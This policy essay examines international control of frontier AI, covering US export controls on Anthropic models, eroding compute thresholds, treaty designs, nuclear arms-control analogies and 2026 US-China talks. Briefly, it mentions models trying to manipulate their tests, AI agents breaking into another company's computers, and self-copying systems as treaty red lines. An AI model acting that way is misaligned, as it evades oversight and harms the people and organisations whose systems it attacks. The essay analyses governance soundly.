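On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day to be sure of complying.

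According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the method revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

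Two weeks later, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5.

Few central authorities have stopped a technology worldwide so quickly. This was possible because the models ran on computers that one company controlled, and customers only had access to the models. Foreign governments whose citizens and businesses used the models had no part in the decisions to stop them or bring them back.

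### How a compute threshold erodes

An order like that would do nothing about a model whose developer had already published its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few are enough to run a copy. Chip controls therefore hinder training a dangerous model more than using one, and they become mostly ineffective once somebody has published the model. Chinese developers have published several of the strongest open models, so the technology also spreads from the country that the controls are meant to hold back.

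A limit on training also weakens as methods become more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the factor is *r*, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. The last column shows how long 750 H100s, the limit in the November rule, would take to train it.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After three years | Time on 750 chips after three years |
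|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Over 10 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 143 days |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 18 days |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 26 minutes |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast because it extends the highest estimate for three years without a pause. But even in the middle rows, a limit that looks harmlessly low in 2026 could, by late 2029, allow a model that only the largest companies could have trained three years earlier.

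The authority could lower its threshold every year by the same factor. It would then have to supervise more and more developers, eventually including universities and small companies doing ordinary work. Barnett would also restrict some research into efficiency, but that means watching what scientists think about and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

How much the erosion matters depends on the danger. The leading companies benefit from the same discoveries and have more chips to use them on, so a country with few chips may stay behind however efficient training becomes. That is enough if the aim is to keep a military lead, but not if it is to stop anyone from having a model that can help design a pathogen, because such a model is dangerous even when others have better ones.

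Chinese chip production is also weakening the chokepoint. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Veronika Blablová and Rahman find that Chinese chips are closing the gap on several measures, although Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The controls encourage local production, because a Chinese company that cannot count on Nvidia has a reason to buy a worse domestic chip and help its maker improve.

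### Whose chokepoint it is

A chokepoint gives power to the country that holds it rather than to a common authority. American officials decided which chips China could buy, changed their minds several times in two years, and put Brazil and four Asian countries under new licensing rules without giving them a vote. Some of those decisions served security and others served trade. A government subject to them has little reason to see them as rules for everyone's safety, and it may look for a chokepoint of its own. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that many electronic components need. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on them, then suspended the controls within weeks as part of a truce in which the United States also suspended some export rules.

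The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers a partial answer. Its members also kept power for themselves, and they made an exception to their rules for India when it suited them. But they used that power to make buyers accept inspections by an international agency to which the buyers belonged. Countries that make chips could likewise sell only to buyers that accept common inspections, and accept the same inspections at home. American export rules do not currently require American companies to accept such inspections.

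The better reply is that a chokepoint gives governments time to set up a common authority. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Barnett warns that if governments let chips spread untracked now, they may be unable to restrain AI later even if they all want to. This argument doesn't depend on trusting the United States with permanent control, but it holds only if governments use the time, and cutting China off from chips may make it less willing to negotiate.

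There may be little time to use control over chips. Ansari estimates that developing and spreading the hardware a treaty needs would take about as long as chip production is likely to remain concentrated. Secure meters might be common by late 2031 at the earliest. If training becomes three times as efficient each year until then, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2026 will take about 4 × 10²³, or 1/243 as many.

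## Whether the lessons hold for an international AI body

To use the present concentration of chips to set up a common authority over AI, governments would first have to agree on what that authority should do. The main proposals differ on whether the rules would bind companies or governments and whether the authority would have its own inspectors.

### Four designs

The best-known design is based on nuclear inspection. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI systems far more capable than today's. An international authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers released their systems. It would be much stronger than the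 IAEA, which cannot order a reactor to close. It would be closer to the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946, except that companies would still own the technology.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries instead of firms. An International AI Organization would check whether each government supervised its own AI developers properly. Members would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country AI chips. The scheme would not cover military AI.

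Aviation already has a system of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. It downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. American officials did not have to inspect every Mexican aircraft, and the restriction gave the airlines a reason to want a stricter regulator at home.

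Certification would be harder to apply to AI. A customs officer can find out which country registered an aircraft, but not whether a manufacturer used an uncertified AI system in designing a car. The penalty would also be weak against the United States and China, the leading developers of AI. They are also the two largest importing countries, so if either stayed out, the other members would have to give up trade with one of their biggest customers.

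The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, wants a treaty to stop anyone from building it. Its draft of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a small hidden group would be of little use.

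Each government would enforce these limits at home, and the others would check that it did. Each would also have to ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Members could go as far as sabotaging or destroying the AI hardware of countries outside the coalition. The draft therefore includes the military force that Hamilton thought every league of sovereign governments would eventually need. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

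The narrowest design comes from Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to chair the risk group of FATF, the body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two governments agree only about catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission or help someone to cause a biological disaster. They would choose warning signs in advance:

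- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in the use of chips;
- methods of development that leave people less able to see what a system is doing.

If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause certain kinds of development before anyone reached it. They would not have to agree on privacy, censorship, military use or a permanent limit on the pace of development.

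Someone would still have to decide whether a sign had appeared. Two governments can count chips and compare their figures, but they could argue for months about whether a model had tried to manipulate a test, and the company that ran the test would hold most of the evidence. The country in the lead would have more reason to argue. Such a pact would work best if it put the numbers and the response in writing, as Hamilton advised for treaties.

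Some of the people who would have to slow down AI development want governments to prepare for it. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, did not ask for a pause now. They argued that no company could safely slow down by itself.

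### How well nuclear control worked

Supporters of an AI inspectorate often argue by analogy that governments can control AI in the same way as nuclear technology. The analogy depends on nuclear control having worked well enough and on AI resembling nuclear technology in the respects that mattered, and both premises need testing.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only nine have them. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. If the aim was to keep the number of nuclear powers small, the result is much better than Kennedy feared.

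Governments had reasons besides the treaty to go without nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan had American protection, which reduced their need for a bomb. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which also depended on it for protection, to stop working towards one. Inspectors supported these decisions by showing each country that its neighbours were keeping their promises. Governments might not have similar reasons to cooperate with an AI body, because no ally can offer a country a guarantee that replaces having its own AI industry.

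Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and whether a similar result would be good for AI depends on the danger. Countries with nuclear weapons have avoided a nuclear war partly through fear of retaliation and partly through luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty that allowed nine of them would have failed. But keeping the best tools to nine governments would be a considerable success if the main danger is that AI makes cyberattacks easier.

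The IAEA also mainly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, though all five have offered some of their civilian plants for inspection. An AI body that copied this arrangement would mainly inspect countries without leading AI laboratories, such as Finland and Kenya, and do little to inspect the leading laboratories in the United States and China.

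Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for restraining the leaders. In a 1987 treaty, they agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases and factories for 13 years, until the right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019. Two hostile governments can thus accept intrusive checks on each other for a long time. However, both had decided they could do without these missiles, and they kept thousands of other weapons.

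### Where AI resembles other dangerous technologies

The table compares AI with four technologies that governments have tried to control by treaty. The entries are rough judgements, and several would differ for a particular country.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentration of inputs** | High: bomb material is very hard to make | Low: many firms make the ingredients | Very low: a tiny sample can grow | High: few companies made the gases | High for training; low for running a copied model |
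| **Visibility** | Medium: plants are large, but Iraq hid some | Low: weapons plants resemble ordinary ones | Very low | High: the gases stay in the air | Medium: outsiders can see a data centre but not its work |
| **Number of capable actors** | Nine armed states, and more that could build a bomb | Most industrial countries and some terrorists | Many states, and possibly small groups | Few producers at first | A few leading companies, but many users of published models |
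| **Military value** | Very high | Limited against a protected army | Uncertain, since disease can spread back | None | High, and hard to separate from civilian value |
| **Cost of restraint** | Low for protected allies, high for countries that fear attack | Low | Low | Moderate until companies had substitutes | High |
| **Speed of change** | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Very fast |

AI is most like nuclear technology while a company is training a large model, because training needs scarce equipment and a building that satellites can see. Once the company publishes the model or a thief copies it, AI is more like a pathogen that anyone can grow. An inspectorate could therefore do much more to control a model during training than after it has been published or stolen.

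The analogy is weakest on what governments would have to give up. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up a weapon they didn't particularly want, and kept the right to build power stations. Governments that banned chemical weapons kept their chemical industries, and makers of ozone-damaging gases could sell substitutes. Training a more capable AI model, however, may lead to better medical research, better software and a more dangerous system all at once, so limiting training means giving up all three. The loss is smaller if people can keep using existing models, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would mostly allow.

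The other serious difference is how fast the technology changes. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and the treaty took effect in 1970. If AI training became three times as efficient every year, which is near the bottom of the estimates Barnett cites, a limit proposed at the start of a twelve-year negotiation would be more than 500,000 times too loose by the end.

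In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Earlier talks had failed for years because the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree on how many inspections they needed to detect underground tests. The negotiators left those tests out and banned the ones that each country could detect from outside. An AI agreement could similarly start with very large training runs and leave out research on efficiency, which is much harder to observe. Its parties would have to accept that this research would continue and gradually weaken the limit, just as underground nuclear testing continued for decades.

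### A promise that nobody can check

Many opponents of a treaty think this comparison is too generous, because governments cannot verify promises about AI at all. The United States would know that its own companies had slowed down but would have to take China's word that Chinese companies had done the same, and China would have the same problem. The fear has some basis, since as of 2026 no one has a reliable way to prove that a secret model is safe or that scientists have stopped a particular line of research.

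In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined how governments had checked three kinds of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI development on thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Engineers would have to develop secure ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Governments would have to set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could expand it quickly once they had the will. Neither preparation was far advanced by late 2026, so Baker's argument is a stronger case for starting the work than for trusting a treaty signed now.

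Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and costly enough, that keeping the agreement becomes the rational choice. A simple calculation shows what imperfect checks can contribute. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This government restrains itself** | 10 | −20 |
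| **This government races** | 8 | −5 |

If *p* is the chance that the other side restrains itself, restraint is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 8*p* − 5(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only when a side is more than 88 per cent confident that its rival will also show restraint.

If inspectors cannot prevent cheating but usually notice it early, the honest side can start again before it falls far behind. The worst outcome then improves from −20 to −8, and restraint becomes the better choice once *p* is above 60 per cent. Imperfect inspection therefore helps even when it doesn't make the other side more honest, because it reduces the harm from misplaced trust.

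If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, a government would prefer to race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, and only a penalty for cheating could restrain it. The central disagreement is over which number is right. Wagman argues that neither country gains if someone loses control of a powerful AI system. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to the Associated Press report *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026). Inspectors could reduce a government's fear of falling behind, but they could not persuade it that winning would be dangerous.

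### A call from twenty countries

On 21 September 2026, during the annual gathering of leaders at the United Nations, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal asked companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passed certain levels of ability.

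The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States and China did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text creates no agency or binding rule and does not name the levels of ability that would trigger a meeting. Even so, having signatories from several continents would make it harder to dismiss an AI body as a project of rich countries alone.

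Britain and France also stayed out, but apparently because they preferred other forums. The British prime minister wanted to develop safety standards through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). France arranged a UN Security Council meeting on AI two days after the appeal. There, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with limited agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also asked for verification that could keep pace with the technology, common tests for loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents. Governments that have already renounced biological weapons would give up little by accepting the ban, so their agreement would be weak evidence of whether they would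 accept a limit on training.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected that a treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and holding AI developers liable. He is right that those governments need no treaty to punish a company on their territory. But the same laws would do nothing about a Chinese company that had no business in either place. Fear of losing to such companies is one of the main reasons Washington gives for not regulating American ones.

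The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, could supply governments with common facts. Its 40 members review the evidence but do not recommend particular policies. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, reports that the panel said July's break-in at Hugging Face had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. The scientists who detected banned CFC-11 could sample the air without permission, but the panel has no power to enter a company and examine its models.

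President Emmanuel Macron of France obtained a separate declaration on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and companies promised to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten companies signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The United States and China did not sign either. Of the six countries that signed, only France had not already supported the September appeal.

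The ten companies themselves promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, among other things. The declaration therefore reaches AI developers without waiting for each government to pass a law, but they face no penalty for breaking their promises. It also sets no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments missing from both declarations, were meanwhile discussing how to notify each other of AI incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed this on 20 September during about eight hours of talks in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this first AI dialogue with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

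CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that when President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned to exchange views again by November. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, but doubts that it will work as well, because nobody has defined an AI incident, whereas everyone understood what a nuclear emergency was. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have to tell Beijing if an American company's agents broke into another American company's computers, as happened in July.

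The Cold War example suggests that the definition can come later. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a list of events to report until 1971, eight years after the hotline opened. The list included accidental or unauthorised events that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects on missile-warning systems that could create a risk of war. An AI channel could likewise start with a few events that both sides would recognise, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and attacking computers abroad.

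At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed some limits on AI, which they called "red lines". No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should help to design weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. The signatories included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist in China. The limits overlap with Wagman's list of catastrophes, so experts from rival countries can agree on what to fear. But the signatories had no authority to commit their governments, and they did not have to decide who would inspect whose laboratories.

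Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but did not say what they were. The other accounts give little reason to believe that there was a detailed agreement:

- EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account describes no specific safety mechanism.
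- In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese side promises greater cooperation on AI, and neither side announces a major breakthrough.
- Bessent told an American television channel that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
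- VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

Xi had already made a narrower promise in November 2024, when he and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise Bessent described would cover far more decisions, but it would be very hard to check, and a commander who approved a machine's recommendation within two seconds could claim to have kept it. It would also not slow the training of more capable models.

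In public the leaders took opposite positions on international rules. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, though he also said people had to watch it carefully. Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control. His position may be sincere, but he gives up little by taking it, because a general call for coordination does not require China to let inspectors into its data centres.

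American export controls make the bargain harder. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to chips three days before the meeting in Shenzhen. In a September essay, Amodei had called for both cooperation with China and continued chip restrictions, and China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering" and "confrontation". Amodei's two aims are compatible, since a government can slow a rival while offering to negotiate. But Chinese officials have reason to ask whether an agreement to slow AI would also bind the United States or only make China's disadvantage permanent.

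The two presidents had another chance to discuss AI within weeks. G20 leaders were due to meet on 14 and 15 December at a Trump family resort near Miami (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026), and at the start of the month Trump said that Xi would attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). They already had tariffs and an expiring trade truce to discuss. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, had reported in July that the United States had cut the wider group's agenda, leaving other members less opportunity to take part.

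### Whether two countries should go first

The main complaint against an arrangement between Washington and Beijing is that it excludes other countries. The Tribune warns that talks about stability between two powers could turn into an effort to write rules for the other 191 members of the United Nations. A private channel would not let those countries verify anything. India also worries that international rules will freeze the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. For a similar reason, it refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear powers.

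The usual reply is that only the United States and China need to bind themselves at first, because they have most of the computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the paper's dataset and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only part of the world's machines, so the true shares may differ. If the figures are roughly right, a pact between the two countries on the largest training runs could cover about nine tenths of the relevant capacity. Two governments can also punish each other's breaches more credibly than a large group can, as Barrett argued about the Great Lakes.

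Nuclear diplomacy partly supports that order. The three governments that wrote the test ban of 1963 opened it to all countries, and most eventually joined, although France and China refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with Ireland's proposal but moved forward after Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts in 1967. The countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including the disarmament promise and the regular reviews, but no way to enforce them. Middle powers that join an AI treaty late would do well to ask for something they can withhold or inspect.

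A two-country pact would also cover some dangers much better than others. It could slow the most expensive training runs if the companies could not move their chips to the Gulf or South-East Asia. It would do little about a published model that a small group anywhere could adapt to help design a pathogen. The remaining tenth of the computing power could be enough to cause that kind of disaster, and the two governments would need help from other countries' police, laboratories and DNA suppliers.

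Some middle powers have more influence than their share of computing power suggests. The Netherlands signed both declarations, and its government licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. South Korea, home to most of the companies that make AI memory, did not sign the September appeal. Together, the two countries could require American and Chinese buyers alike to accept inspections as a condition of sale. They would risk a dispute with the United States, which protects South Korea with troops and the Netherlands through NATO.
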